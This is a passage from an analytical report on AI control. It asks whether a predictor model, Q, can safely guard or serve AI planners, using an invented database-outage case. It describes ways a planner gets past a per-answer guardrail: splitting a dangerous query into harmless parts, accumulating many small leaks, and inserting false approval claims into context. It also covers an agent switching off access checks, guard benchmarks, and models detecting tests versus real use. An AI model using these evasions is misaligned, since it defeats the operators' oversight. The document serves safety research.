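The rule applies to one answer at a time, but planners send many queries. Suppose α is 0.01, far stricter than before, and 1,000 answers each add 0.005 to the log-odds of a leak. All of them pass. If the effects add up, the log-odds rise by 5, which multiplies the odds by about 148 and raises the risk from 0.01 per cent to about 1.5 per cent.

A program can easily use a thousand answers. The four-step search with 1,296 end points uses 1,554 probabilities to choose a single action, and most of them concern situations that will never arise. It would be hard to say that releasing any one of them makes a leak noticeably more likely.

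A planner can also break a dangerous query into harmless-looking parts. Suppose the program sends Q two ordinary diagnostic queries. The first is for the probability that the access checks are blocking the database's connections, and Q returns 0.95. The second is for the probability that the database will start once those connections go through, and Q returns 0.98. Multiplying the answers gives 0.93, the probability that the scaffold withheld.

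The effect of several answers together may not equal the sum of their separate effects. Ten answers that reveal the same fact have little more effect than one, while an answer that supplies the last missing piece of information may have more effect than all the earlier answers combined.

A_safe, the limit in LawZero's safety bound, does cover accumulation, because it applies to the whole deployment compared with never answering. If A_safe is 1, the thousand answers above would together reach five times the limit, even though each passed its own test against α.

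Bengio and colleagues mention several ways to connect the two limits and leave the details to later work. One is to divide A_safe equally among a fixed number of releases. For 1,000 releases and an A_safe of 1, each answer could add at most 0.001. That would stop the slow build-up, but it would also block the backup estimate, which adds 0.42, and the operator would have to restart the server without it.

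Another scheme is a running budget, which would let the backup estimate through and leave 0.58 for everything else. But one careless customer could use up the budget for everybody. The budget could reset with each task, but then a patient planner could get around it by starting a new task. All of these schemes also need an established relation between the effects of individual answers and their combined effect, which Bengio and colleagues do not supply.

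Any such scheme needs a record of past queries. Q is stateless, so the scaffold has to keep the record and include it in the context c, just as the maintenance program includes its own history in each query. Bengio and colleagues treat this record as optional. For a guardrail that faces planners it seems close to essential, because the query about connections going through looks quite different next to the earlier one about access checks. (A planner that spreads its queries over several accounts is a problem for the provider's monitoring.)

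A record does not solve the problem of slow build-up, though. The rule compares releasing an answer with withholding it, and by the 501st query both sides of the comparison include the effects of the first 500 answers. Each new answer can therefore seem to add little, even when the total effect is large. To catch the build-up, the scaffold has to compare the total effect of the answers so far with what would have happened if none had been released.

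Some evidence suggests that a history helps. *SciTrace* (Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that use software tools to do scientific research. The researchers collected 80 tasks in which an existing monitor had approved every tool call but GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated the whole sequence unsafe. Their own checker, which examined each proposed call together with all the calls before it, caught 63 of the 80 (78.8 per cent).

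In one of these tasks, an agent looked up a pathogen's genome, searched for antibiotic-resistance sites and then requested a protein-structure prediction. The checker blocked the prediction request and redirected the agent to a harmless organism. The checker did worse in information science, catching 9 of 14 cases, perhaps because Swaminathan and colleagues had designed it mainly around dangerous laboratory work.

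SciTrace also carries a risk level forward from one stage of the research to the next. The level is the highest of any single warning so far, and it rises another step when certain kinds of risk occur together. This works for a few clear warnings but would not catch a thousand tiny increases of the same kind, since the largest of them is still tiny.

The results call for some caution, because GPT-4o's scores agreed only moderately with human scores in physics and materials science. The checks also made each run about 37 to 44 per cent slower. Still, the results are a good reason to give a predictor the whole sequence when it serves as a guard.

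### Stopping halfway through a task

The rule treats "noprediction" as the cautious choice. Bengio and colleagues state this as an assumption, which holds when nothing happens after the scaffold declines to answer. The assumption is reasonable when a person asks about toxins, but a program that is refused an answer partway through a repair may leave things worse than it found them.

*Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario close to the database case. To recover missing invoices, an agent decrypts a backup into a temporary file. If it stops before deleting the file, other jobs on the same machine can read customers' financial records. Every action up to that point was permissible, and the danger comes from not deleting the file.

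If the scaffold withholds an answer at that point and the maintenance program stops, the guardrail will have helped cause the leak it was meant to prevent.

In principle the formula takes this into account, because Q's estimate of the harm after "noprediction" should include the abandoned file. But this makes the rule lenient towards other answers whenever abstaining is dangerous. If stopping now carries a leak risk of 0.40 and releasing the next answer would lead to an action with a risk of 0.50, the difference in log-odds is only +0.41, so at α = 1 the scaffold releases the answer.

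Comparing the answer with a better alternative solves this problem. Bengio and colleagues say that a guardrail on an agent's actions needs a conservative default action or policy to use when the proposed action looks riskier. If the program had a clean-up routine that deleted the temporary file and reduced the leak risk to 0.03, the same answer would add 3.48 compared with running the routine, and the scaffold would withhold it.

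Such a fallback must work from any point at which the program might have to stop, so the program needs to keep a list of what it has changed, such as files it has decrypted, checks it has switched off, and access it has granted. The fallback should undo those changes, or finish them where undoing them is more dangerous, and then call a person. It also can't depend on answers that the guardrail might withhold, so people have to write and test it before the task begins. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists stopping safely among the abilities evaluators should test in autonomous research systems, along with keeping to permissions and passing hard cases to human reviewers.

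A guardrail could also suggest a safer alternative. SciTrace does this when it blocks a tool call. Compared with the older monitor, safe redirections rose by 12.2 percentage points and outright refusals by only 5.9. If Q were the guard, another model would have to propose the alternatives.

Feng and colleagues measured how well current models notice unfinished safety work. They gathered 240 records of agents doing programming and command-line tasks, and two software engineers checked every record. In half of the records, the agent left at least one necessary safety step undone. Of the 14 existing models they tested, the best, Claude Opus 4.8, found 48.97 per cent of the missing steps. None of the models built specifically as guards found more than 5.60 per cent, and one of them, Llama Guard 3, reported nothing missing in any record.

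Five of the stronger general models found, on average, 42.82 per cent of missing steps when the agent had taken at most four actions since the earliest one arose, and 25.48 per cent when it had taken more than sixteen. A guard is therefore most likely to miss something when the planner is long-running.

Feng and colleagues got considerably better results by training a small model on 40,000 synthetic examples. The trained model found 57.52 per cent of the missing steps. When they passed its findings to a coding agent that was about to finish, the share of 186 tasks that the agent completed both correctly and securely rose from 6.5 to 15.1 per cent. The agent still failed most tasks or completed them insecurely.

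LawZero's rule would not catch a missing step by itself, because the scaffold applies the rule when it is about to release an answer, and a program that has finished requests no more answers. Someone would have to set up the scaffold to query Q before the program exits, for example about how likely customer data is to leak if the program stops now. Q might answer that query well.

### Guard models on ordinary computer tasks

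The maintenance program has a harmless goal but takes a harmful shortcut. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested guard models on this kind of case, using agents that operated a desktop computer through its normal interface. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history from a browser, and the quick way to do it deletes the rest of the browsing history too.

In the first part of the study, a guard model received the user's instruction, the current screen and one proposed action, and labelled the action as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. People had labelled all 324 examples from the same information. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, matched their labels 79.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.3 per cent for GPT 5.1 and 60.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

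The average combines very different results on easy and hard cases. Gemini made no mistakes on actions from ordinary runs. Another 58 actions came from tasks in which the researchers had changed the computer's files or settings so that a tempting shortcut would do damage. No model scored above 0.48 on these actions in macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives each of the three labels equal weight. These hard cases resemble the access checks.

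A guard's score on one test may be a poor predictor of its score on another. DeAction, a guard that other researchers built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, reportedly reached 84 per cent accuracy on the benchmark its makers published with it. On OSGuard it reached 58 per cent and caught only about a fifth of the unsafe actions.

In the second part of the study, an agent carried out 45 complete tasks that contained such shortcuts. When the guard blocked an action, it returned a short explanation, and the agent could revise its proposal twice before the run ended.

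| Outcome of 45 tasks | Without a guard | With the Gemini guard |
|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 28 (62.2%) | 28 (62.2%) |
| Completed unsafely | 17 (37.8%) | 15 (33.3%) |
| Stopped after repeated blocks | – | 2 (4.4%) |

The guard made one unsafe run safe and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that had been safe without it. A change of two unsafe runs in 45 could easily be chance, so this is weak evidence that the guard helped. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan suggest that the hazards that mislead agents are also hard for guards to recognise.

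The language models behind these guards date from late 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. But the best existing models that Feng and colleagues tested are more recent, and even they missed more than half of the unfinished safety steps. Even with better models, a control can evaluate only the actions that cross the point where it is placed (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026, *guardscope*).

Nobody has run these tests on Q. It might do better than the guards above because it would return a probability instead of a label, so designers could set the threshold to suit the harm, and because its training would give real weight to queries about harm. If an honest predictor were unsure whether the user wanted to keep the other browsing history, it should report a middling risk, and a low threshold would then block the action.

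But Q would need the same information that the current guards failed to use, including what is on the machine and what its owner would mind losing. When Q both supplies the planner's estimates and acts as the guard, missing information affects both roles. If Q fails to predict that switching off the checks would expose customer data, it will rate the action highly and also pass it as safe. Lu and Bengio therefore want a predictor's warnings to work alongside independent verification and operational controls elsewhere in the system. For the database, a simple permission setting could prevent the maintenance program from changing the access checks.

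## The case for giving forecasts instead of plans

An alternative to a guardrail, which withholds some of Q's answers, is to limit Q to forecasting. Someone names an option, and Q forecasts what would happen if a person or program took it, including side effects. Q never proposes or recommends options. A person, or code that an auditor can read, does that instead.

In the database case, anyone who queried Q about switching off the access checks would get both 0.93 for a running database and 0.60 for a leak. Fornasiere and colleagues start from a similar idea, that scientific theories aim to describe what is, not prescribe what ought to be.

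This rule has to cover which statements people may submit, because a program can get recommendations from Q even though Q only returns probabilities. For example, the program could have Q score the statement "The engineer who got the database running switched off the access checks", do the same with a similar statement for every other repair, and treat the repair with the highest score as advice.

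### What worked for others and what would work now

Asking "What did those who succeeded do?", which is P(action | goal), can lead to a different choice of action than asking "Would this work?", which is P(goal | do(action)).

Suppose engineers dealt with 100 similar database outages. They used a common repair in 90 of them, and it worked 45 times. They used a rare repair in the other 10, and it worked 9 times. The common repair accounts for 45 of the 54 successes, or 83 per cent, so a program that copies the typical success picks it and fixes the database half the time. If each repair's success rate reflects its real effect, the interventional query gives 0.50 for the common repair and 0.90 for the rare one, so a program that uses this query picks the rare one.

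The program could also choose at random, in the same 83 to 17 proportion found among the successes. It would then succeed about 57 per cent of the time, only slightly better than the engineers' 54 per cent.

A stricter condition changes the result. Suppose each engineer always uses the same repair, and the program uses only data from engineers who succeeded four times in a row. The common repair has a weight of 0.9 × 0.5⁴ = 0.056 and the rare one 0.1 × 0.9⁴ = 0.066, so the rare repair is slightly ahead. If the condition is ten successes in a row, the rare repair has 98 per cent of the total weight. Requiring more successes moves the program's output further from what engineers ordinarily do.

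All this assumes that the rare repair itself causes the 90 per cent success rate. Perhaps engineers use it only when they find a corrupted index, which happens on 10 nights in 100. It might work 90 per cent of the time on those nights and 20 per cent on others, while the common repair might never work on a corrupted index but work 50 per cent of the time on other nights. A program that can't tell whether the index is corrupted would then succeed with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27 using the rare repair, and 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 using the common one. The engineers' record is the same as before, but the common repair is now the better choice for the program.

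Doctors face the same problem when they use prediction models to choose treatments. *The risks of risk assessment* (2024) calls such errors causal blind spots. A forecaster that takes success rates directly from past records can give a planner bad advice even if it reports those rates accurately.

### Safety and usefulness

The interventional query is usually more useful to a planner, and it is riskier for the same reason. The program takes the option with the highest number, however strange it is. P(action | goal) also depends on how often people choose an action, and people often avoid actions for reasons not written into the goal.

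Suppose engineers restore a backup in 60 outages out of 100 and switch off the access checks in one, because most of them worry about leaks. If restoring a backup succeeds 80% of the time and switching off the checks succeeds 93% of the time, successful engineers restore a backup about 50 times as often as they switch off the checks. A program that imitated successful engineers would restore the backup, even though its goal doesn't mention leaks. It would also miss any repair that was both unusual and better.

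*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines how people could safely use a powerful language model as a predictor of the world. It warns against using such a model directly for planning. If a predictor forecasts what a set of cameras will show, and a planner picks whichever action leads to the most happy people on camera, the planner could easily pick an action that only makes people look happy there. Similarly, if the program measures success by the status page, a repair that only resets the page could score well.

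Hubinger and colleagues think direct planning would probably require access to the predictor's latent knowledge, meaning its internal estimate of what is really going on. LawZero's Q takes statements about the world itself rather than about camera images, which should help. But Bengio and colleagues (2026) say this only partly solves the problem, because a network might represent things it cannot express as statements.

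Hubinger and colleagues prefer a use closer to P(action | goal). They would have the model predict what capable people would produce under good conditions, such as a research paper from a strong team. In 2023 they considered this the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work out of language models. The approach can't go much beyond that level because it relies on predicting people.

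Conditioning a prediction model on an outcome also becomes dangerous when people are unlikely to achieve that outcome. An exceptionally strong game of chess was evidence of exceptional human players in 1990, but by 2022 it was almost certainly evidence of a computer. Likewise, if a user asks what a complete solution to a very hard problem looks like, the model may infer that an AI wrote the solution, possibly to manipulate the reader.

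Suppose the model assigns a 1 in 10,000 chance that a malign superintelligence already exists, predicts that such an AI would fake whatever the user's condition describes, and assigns a 1 in 1,000,000 chance that people solve the problem in time. Given that a solution appears, the odds are then about 100 to 1 that the malign AI wrote it. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that a condition stops being safe once it is less likely than the existence of such an AI. This risk doesn't require the model to be superintelligent itself, since even a person trying their best to write what a malign superintelligence would write wouldn't be a good adviser.

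This danger depends heavily on how ambitious the goal is. It hardly applies to database repairs, which succeed more than half the time. For very ambitious goals, it is a good reason to forecast named options, because the condition in P(goal | do(action)) is an action that somebody could simply take. If success is very unlikely, Q can return a very low number without having to infer who might have achieved it. But something has to generate the options, and a second model that does so by assuming success would bring the problem back.

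LawZero's safety bound addresses part of this worry. According to Bengio and colleagues, the errors it covers include giving a hidden malicious agent more weight than the accurate posterior does. Hubinger and colleagues are worried about a case where the accurate posterior itself points to such an agent, and the bound doesn't help there.

### Mistaking an action for evidence

The "do" matters for actions the program has already taken as well as for those it is considering. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows the errors that result from leaving it out.

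One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. A predictor learns from the record of an expert who knew which box held the prize and always opened that one. The record doesn't include what the expert knew. The predictor correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

Now the predictor has to choose a box itself. It picks at random, as its own estimates suggest, and gets box 1. It adds this choice to its context as if the expert had made it. Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box that somebody opens. Bayes' rule gives

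P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1.

The predictor is now certain that box 1 contains the prize, though the real chance is one half. If it had picked box 2, it would have been just as certain that the prize was there. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. The calculation is right when an expert picks the box, because the expert's choice depends on where the prize is, but it is wrong when the box is picked at random.

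Treating the choice as an intervention removes the factor for how an expert would have chosen:

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = P(θ = 1) = ½.

The difference is even clearer if the predictor opens box 1 and finds the frog. Without the "do", Bayes' rule gives 0/0, because the expert never finds a frog. With the "do", the predictor can infer from the frog that the prize is in box 2. Ortega and colleagues summarize the lesson by saying that one should learn from the effects of one's actions and not from the actions themselves.

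The maintenance program could make the same mistake with its own history. Its record shows the access checks off since 01:40. If Q reads this as an engineer's decision, it may infer that somebody diagnosed the checks as the fault, and its later estimates will be wrong. So the scaffold should mark every past action as an intervention and leave the results as ordinary observations:

Q(goal | do(a₁), o₁, …, do(aₜ), oₜ, do(a)).

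Conditioning on a goal can cause a similar delusion, because choosing a goal is also an action. In the corrupted-index example, the index is corrupted on 10 nights in 100, but 9 of the 54 successes happened on those nights. Conditioning on success therefore raises the probability of a corrupted index from 10 to 17 per cent, even though the program has only stated a goal and has no new evidence about the server.

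The remedy depends on knowing what causes what. If somebody waited for the choice and then always put the prize in the chosen box, opening box 1 would guarantee the prize, and the "do" calculation would correctly return 1. The problem also shrinks when the predictor can observe most of what the expert knew, because both calculations then agree. It is therefore smaller for a planner with detailed server logs than for one with only a list of past repairs.

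### Forecasts that change the outcome

Publishing a forecast is also an action, and Bengio and colleagues require the predictor Q to treat it as one. Adding "Q published 0.7" to a query may change Q's estimates of the future but must not change its estimates of the past.

Suppose the operator asks Q whether the database will be running by morning. If the forecast is at least 0.5, the operator keeps the night crew at work, and the chance of success is 0.7. If the forecast is lower, the operator sends the crew home, and the chance is 0.05. Publishing either 0.7 or 0.05 would make that forecast correct. A forecast of 0.3 would be too high, because the operator would send the crew home.

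A forecast q is self-consistent if it satisfies the fixed-point condition

q = Q(y | x, do(publish q)),

where y is the statement that the database will be running and x is the context. The operator's habits produce two fixed points here, and other habits might produce none. Suppose the operator calls in extra help only when the forecast is below 0.5, which raises the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.7. Then every low forecast turns out too low and every high one too high. In such cases, Bengio and colleagues would let the scaffold publish a number that comes close to satisfying the condition. The best it can do in this example is miss by about 0.2, with a forecast near 0.5.

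When two forecasts are both self-consistent, choosing the more accurate one can give the worse result. The expected squared error of a self-consistent forecast q is q(1 − q), which is 0.21 for a forecast of 0.7 and about 0.05 for a forecast of 0.05. If developers selected predictors for accuracy, they would favour one that forecast 0.05, and the crew would be sent home.

Hubinger and colleagues describe this danger more generally. Even a predictor that only tries to make its current answer accurate has an incentive to push the world towards predictable outcomes, and these are often bad. For example, dead people are easier to predict than living ones. They also point out that a language model's training data doesn't settle whether the model will account for its own influence, since its predictions never influenced that data.

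LawZero's audited rule for choosing among self-consistent forecasts could prefer the one with less predicted harm. If a prolonged outage counted as a harm, the system would then publish 0.7. Hubinger and colleagues remark that choosing predictions for the outcomes they produce amounts to building an agent. They have a point, because a system meant only to forecast would be using its forecasts to decide what happens, although an auditor can at least read LawZero's rule.

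An accurate forecast can cause harm that nobody intends. Suppose a hospital withholds an operation from patients who a model predicts will die. If they then die, the model looks accurate, even though the operation might have saved some of them. *The risks of risk assessment* cites 2023 work by van Amsterdam and colleagues on accurate models that become harmful self-fulfilling prophecies.

Most of a planner's queries name the options, which avoids most of this problem. Q returns 0.7 given that the crew stays and 0.05 given that it goes home. The operator can then also see what the decision depends on, which a single forecast would hide.

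### Forecasts that assume nobody reads them

Sometimes there is no single action to name. An election forecast, for example, can influence voters in many ways. To keep such forecasts from being self-fulfilling, Bengio and colleagues suggest in their 2025 paper making them for an imagined world where the AI does not exist or has no effect on anything else.

The imagined world needs a plausible reason why nobody reads the answer. People rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so if they do, a model might infer that a hostile AI has taken control. Hubinger and colleagues describe a solution in which people commit, before seeing an answer, to ignoring it if a random number generator produces a certain value. The predictor always forecasts what would happen if its answer were ignored for this reason. If the generator produces that value once in a thousand queries, people can read the forecast in the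 other 999.

Hubinger and colleagues are still rather pessimistic about the idea. The model might suspect that someone has tampered with the generator. Other AI systems might also predict what the answer would have been and act on it, which would restore the answer's influence. The researchers therefore think the imagined world probably has to contain no powerful AI. Such a world is much stranger, and strange conditions bring back the worry about malign authors.

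For a planner, the larger problem is that the forecast may describe a situation that no longer exists once somebody has read it. Suppose the operator would send the crew home unless something changed their mind. A forecast that assumes nobody will read it then gives a 0.05 chance of success. That is correct, but if the operator reads it and decides to keep the crew, the chance is 0.7. This method doesn't make rain forecasts any less accurate, since rain doesn't depend on who reads them. It makes forecasts for named actions only very slightly less accurate, because the action is already fixed.

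### Many forecasts make a plan

The main objection to giving only forecasts is that a program can assemble them into a plan. The maintenance program assembled its plan from three forecasts without requesting a recommendation, so forbidding recommendations would not have stopped it.

Longer plans need more forecasts, but they can need far fewer than one for every possible plan. Suppose a plan has six steps with ten options at each step, and only one of the million possible sequences works. If Q returned only yes or no for complete plans, the program might need a million queries. But Q returns probabilities, so the program can get the probability of success if someone takes a given option now and competent people continue from there. If those estimates are good, it needs ten queries per step, or 60 in total.

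A program can turn Q's probabilities into text. Bengio and colleagues note that Q could in principle reproduce an ordinary language model's next-word predictions by scoring statements about how a text continues. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a program could choose each word in about 16 queries by repeatedly halving the list of candidates. A 200-word plan would take about 3,200 queries.

A rule about statements could block that route, because a query for what some successful person wrote is another form of P(action | goal). The rule could not block the 60 queries about steps, since each specifies an option and requests a prediction of what would follow, which the forecasting view allows.

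A program can still plan when Q is restricted to forecasts, as long as something else supplies the options. Whether the restriction makes planning safer depends on which other safeguards are in place. Its defenders could have Q's forecasts include side effects even when the program doesn't request them, limit how far ahead Q forecasts, or require a person to choose among the options.

### The price of each safeguard

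The scaffold could attach a standard set of harm forecasts to every answer, so the operator would see the 0.60 chance of a leak even without asking about leaks. This would help a person who reads the answer, or a program that gives leaks some weight. The original maintenance program would still compare only the chances of success, so the provider would have to require customers to use code that also takes the harm forecasts into account.

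As with a guardrail, someone has to decide which harms to include. The extra forecasts also take computing power. The search that looked four actions ahead used 1,554 probabilities, and checking 20 harms for each would add 31,080 more. The reports would also show a thief who wants the customer data which repair is most likely to leak it.

**Limiting the time horizon.** Bengio and colleagues (2025) mention short planning horizons as a way to keep an AI from devising complex and dangerous plans. A 24-hour limit would be enough for the database, but Q could not warn anyone that stolen customer data might turn up for sale three weeks later. Exempting forecasts of harms from the limit would allow that warning, but a saboteur could then get a forecast of their own goal by submitting it as a harm, such as "the database is still down next month."

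A short horizon makes it harder to plan a month in advance. If each daily forecast independently has a 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all 30 are right is only about 21 per cent. But a loop that acts and observes each day avoids most of this loss of accuracy, so a short horizon restricts it less than it restricts a program that plans everything beforehand.

Another reason Hubinger and colleagues consider short horizons is that they leave less time for somebody in the predicted world to build a dangerous AI. But short horizons also limit the depth of the research, since ten separate one-year projects may not achieve what one ten-year project would. Feeding each predicted result into the next query doesn't solve this. A year's worth of research that appears overnight is even less likely than the same research after a year of work, so a malign author becomes a more plausible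 explanation. Running many short predictions in parallel is also risky, because if each has an independent chance p of imitating a malign AI, an average of one in every 1/p runs will do so.

One option is to require a person to read the forecasts and choose every action. At two minutes per decision, RPent's 100 rounds of tool calls would take more than three hours, and the morning deadline may have passed by then. The operator could approve a complete plan instead, but that is harder to judge than one repair.

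Hubinger and colleagues doubt that people can reliably tell whether complicated situations far in the future are good or bad. They add that people may bring about an outcome even when they can see it is bad. For example, if someone publishes a forecast that a share price will fall, each shareholder does better by selling, and the price falls.

A less demanding version would require a human to choose only when an action is hard to undo or has a high predicted risk of harm. The program could restart the server by itself but would have to wake the operator before switching off the access checks. This seems a reasonable compromise for a company that wants its own system to be safe, but the model's provider would find it much harder to enforce. The query looks the same whether a person or a script will make the choice, and a script can also submit the approval.

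## The case for recognising planner use and declining

A provider that can't tell whether a person is choosing the actions might want the model to detect when no person is choosing them, and to decline. In the database case, Q would receive the query about the access checks, detect that a program is about to pick a repair by comparing Q's numbers, and return nothing.

The case for declining starts from how little code it takes to turn a predictor into an agent. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) sorts AI systems into five levels by how much the model controls, and illustrates each level with a line or two of code. At the lowest level, the program prints the model's output. At the fourth, the model's output determines whether the program carries out another step. Whoever writes the scaffold chooses the level, and that person often doesn't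 work for the company that trained the model. LawZero can truthfully promise that Q is not an agent, but the promise means little if a customer can make Q part of one in an afternoon, and it would mean more if Q declined to serve as an agent's planner.

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to stop short of fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. They think systems that leave people some control have a better balance of benefits and risks. They would probably accept the maintenance program, with its three fixed repairs. A rule that the model itself must refuse planner use goes further than their position, so it needs additional premises.

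One is that safety evidence from question answering may not apply once a model is in a loop. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, criticise tests that describe a situation to a language model and ask what it would do. Anyone who draws conclusions about agents from such tests assumes that the answers carry over when the model works inside a scaffold. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt this because an agent

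- receives long, messy inputs instead of a short description;
- can combine many small actions instead of picking from a menu;
- gets feedback over many steps;
- works with memory and planning prompts that the scaffold supplies.

Proponents of declining cite experiments in which models refused harmful requests in chat but carried out the same requests as agents. In another experiment they cite, a simple scaffold raised a model's success rate on Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, from about 7 per cent to as much as 74 per cent.

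This criticism applies less to Q than to a chatbot, because an honest predictor should give the same estimate from the same evidence in either setting. But a planner picks the action with the highest estimate, which is more likely than the others to be too high. Suppose 100 possible actions each have a 0.50 chance of success, and Q's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest estimate will average about 0.75, although the chosen action still works only half the time. A test that checked Q's answers one by one would find modest errors and no bias. Bengio and colleagues also exclude agentic scaffolds from their safety argument, so somebody would have to collect evidence about them separately.

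A refusal trained into the model's weights might also work wherever the model runs, unlike the guardrail in the provider's deployment layer. The model doesn't have to estimate how much harm each answer adds, which is useful against a search that collects 1,554 harmless-looking numbers. And if the refusal depends only on how somebody will use an answer, it doesn't reveal whether the answer was promising, as a guardrail's "noprediction" can.

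This last premise is the weakest, because people who have the weights can retrain the model to remove a trained refusal. The refusal would therefore protect more against careless users than malicious ones. The database operator who wrote a careless goal would probably not retrain Q, while a determined saboteur might have done so in advance. Protection against careless goals could still be worth having.

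### Three refusal rules

Declining planner use could mean following any of several rules. Under each rule, the model declines when it classifies a particular statement about the query as true.

- The blanket rule: a program will use this answer to choose an action.
- The missing-check rule: a program will choose an action, and neither a person nor a guardrail will check the choice before the program carries it out.
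- The high-stakes rule: a program will choose an action, and a bad choice could do serious harm.

To compare them in a harmless case, suppose a program is planning a weekend in Porto and asks Q, for each of four trains, how likely the traveller is to arrive before a concert starts.

| Rule | Database repair | Weekend in Porto |
|---|---|---|
| Blanket | Declines | Declines |
| Missing-check | Declines unless the context mentions an engineer or guardrail that approves repairs | Answers if the traveller confirms the booking, declines if the program pays by itself |
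| High-stakes | Declines for the access checks, and perhaps for the other repairs | Answers |

The blanket rule is simple and would prevent the leak, but it would also leave the traveller without help when the worst that could happen is a missed concert. A bigger problem for LawZero is that Q might also refuse queries from guardrails, since they can be the same as queries from planners. An agent that relied on a guardrail would then have to stop or continue without one.

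The missing-check rule is closer to what worries Mitchell and colleagues. They describe a false alarm, which they date to 1980, in which computer systems wrongly showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared several warning systems and found the error. A model that declined to work without such a check would give operators a reason to add one.

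Unfortunately, the scaffold writes the context. The maintenance program could begin every query with "an engineer approves each repair", and Q couldn't check whether that was true. An honest operator might write this sentence when setting up the program and forget to remove it when the engineer changes jobs. The rule could work if the provider ran the approval step itself and confirmed it to Q through a channel that customers can't edit, but then it would work only in deployments where the provider did this.

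Under the high-stakes rule, the model can still do most of the useful work. But to apply the rule, it has to judge how bad the outcome could be, which is close to what a guardrail already does. Unlike with the guardrail, the model would also refuse a user who has made the toxin before and hardly needs advice.

The results also depend on whether the rule applies to each query or to the whole task. If Q declines only the query about the access checks, the program restores the backup, as it did with the guardrail. If Q treats the whole outage as a high-stakes task, it declines all three queries, and the program has no basis for even restoring the backup.

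The high-stakes rule seems the easiest of these to defend, but a guardrail that doesn't need to recognise planners can provide much of the same benefit. The missing-check rule adds something a guardrail doesn't, but it depends more than the other rules on facts the model can't verify.

### What a single query reveals

An agent built on a language model is often easy to recognise because its input usually contains a goal, a list of tools, instructions for formatting the next action, and a log of earlier actions and results. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give an invented example in which a company's agent receives messages about lunch, an email about a new model, a fire safety policy and a list of files, all wrapped in markup. A person asking for advice would be unlikely to type such an input.

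Q receives much less. It never writes a tool call, so the scaffold has no reason to send it a list of tools or a format for its reply. The scaffold sends the goal as the statement Q has to score, which looks like any other statement about the future. For example, a maintenance program, an engineer or a manager could ask how likely it is that "the database is running by morning" if somebody restores the backup.

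Being stateless makes recognition harder still. The maintenance program sends three queries within a second that are identical except for the repair, which would be a strong sign of a planner to anyone who could see all three. Q sees one at a time. (The provider could compare queries across a session, but that's a way of controlling access.)

The history is still a cue that Q is being used in a loop. After a few rounds, the context contains a series of actions and results, and the scaffold should mark each past action with "do" so that Q doesn't treat the program's choices as an expert's. These marks keep the forecasts accurate, and they are also one of the better signs of a loop. But an engineer halfway through an outage might supply much the same history.

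Some invented figures show how much the type of cue matters. Suppose a fifth of all queries come from planners, and a log of timed actions appears in 60 per cent of planners' queries and 5 per cent of others. The presence of a log multiplies the odds that a query comes from a planner by 12, from 1:4 to 3:1, or a 75 per cent chance. A weaker cue, such as a mention of a deadline, might appear in 30 per cent of planners' queries and 25 per cent of others. It would raise the chance only from 20 to 23 per cent. On the first round of the loop, Q probably has only weak cues.

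The log is empty at first and grows with each round, so Q is most likely to recognise a planner after the program has already made changes. A refusal on the fifth round could leave a repair half finished, with a decrypted file still readable. Declining before the first action would be much safer, but Q has the least evidence then. A refusal rule therefore needs a tested fallback, just as a guardrail does.

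### What experiments have measured

Most of the relevant experiments are about whether language models can distinguish a test from real use. Distinguishing use as a planner from use by a person is a different task, but both require a model to work out its circumstances from text.

The Situational Awareness Dataset (2024), an early benchmark, covered seven aspects of what a model can infer about itself and its circumstances. In one part, models classified short excerpts as coming from tests or real use. In 2025 Needham and colleagues built a larger benchmark for this ability alone, with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources.

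Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) updated that work in *EvalDetectBench* with 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They gave each of 12 models a transcript followed by questions such as whether the interaction came from a benchmark or a production setting. For each model, they used a fifth of the transcripts to find the best set of up to five questions out of 20. A transcript's score was the share of the model's answers to those questions that identified it as a test.

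They report the results as AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best, so models released since would probably do better still. Needham and colleagues' best result had been 0.83 overall but 0.95 on agent transcripts, which suggests that the extra material in an agent's input helps.

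These scores show what models can do when someone asks them directly. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, which assumes that the models answer honestly.

Some of the ability also seems to come from style. In a separate experiment, six models each judged real-use transcripts written by all six. Which model wrote a transcript explained 11.25 per cent of the variation in scores, when ideally it would explain none. Every judge rated the transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. A detector of planner use might likewise learn the style of the scaffolds common in its training data and miss a new one.

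The wording of the question also mattered. On two benchmarks of practical work, GPT-5.4 gave scores of 0.05 or less when asked about the motivation behind the interaction, and above 0.89 when asked about its origin. Both answers are defensible, because someone can put a practical task in a benchmark. The three refusal rules could likewise lead to different decisions, since a model might recognise that a program is involved without knowing whether anyone is checking it.

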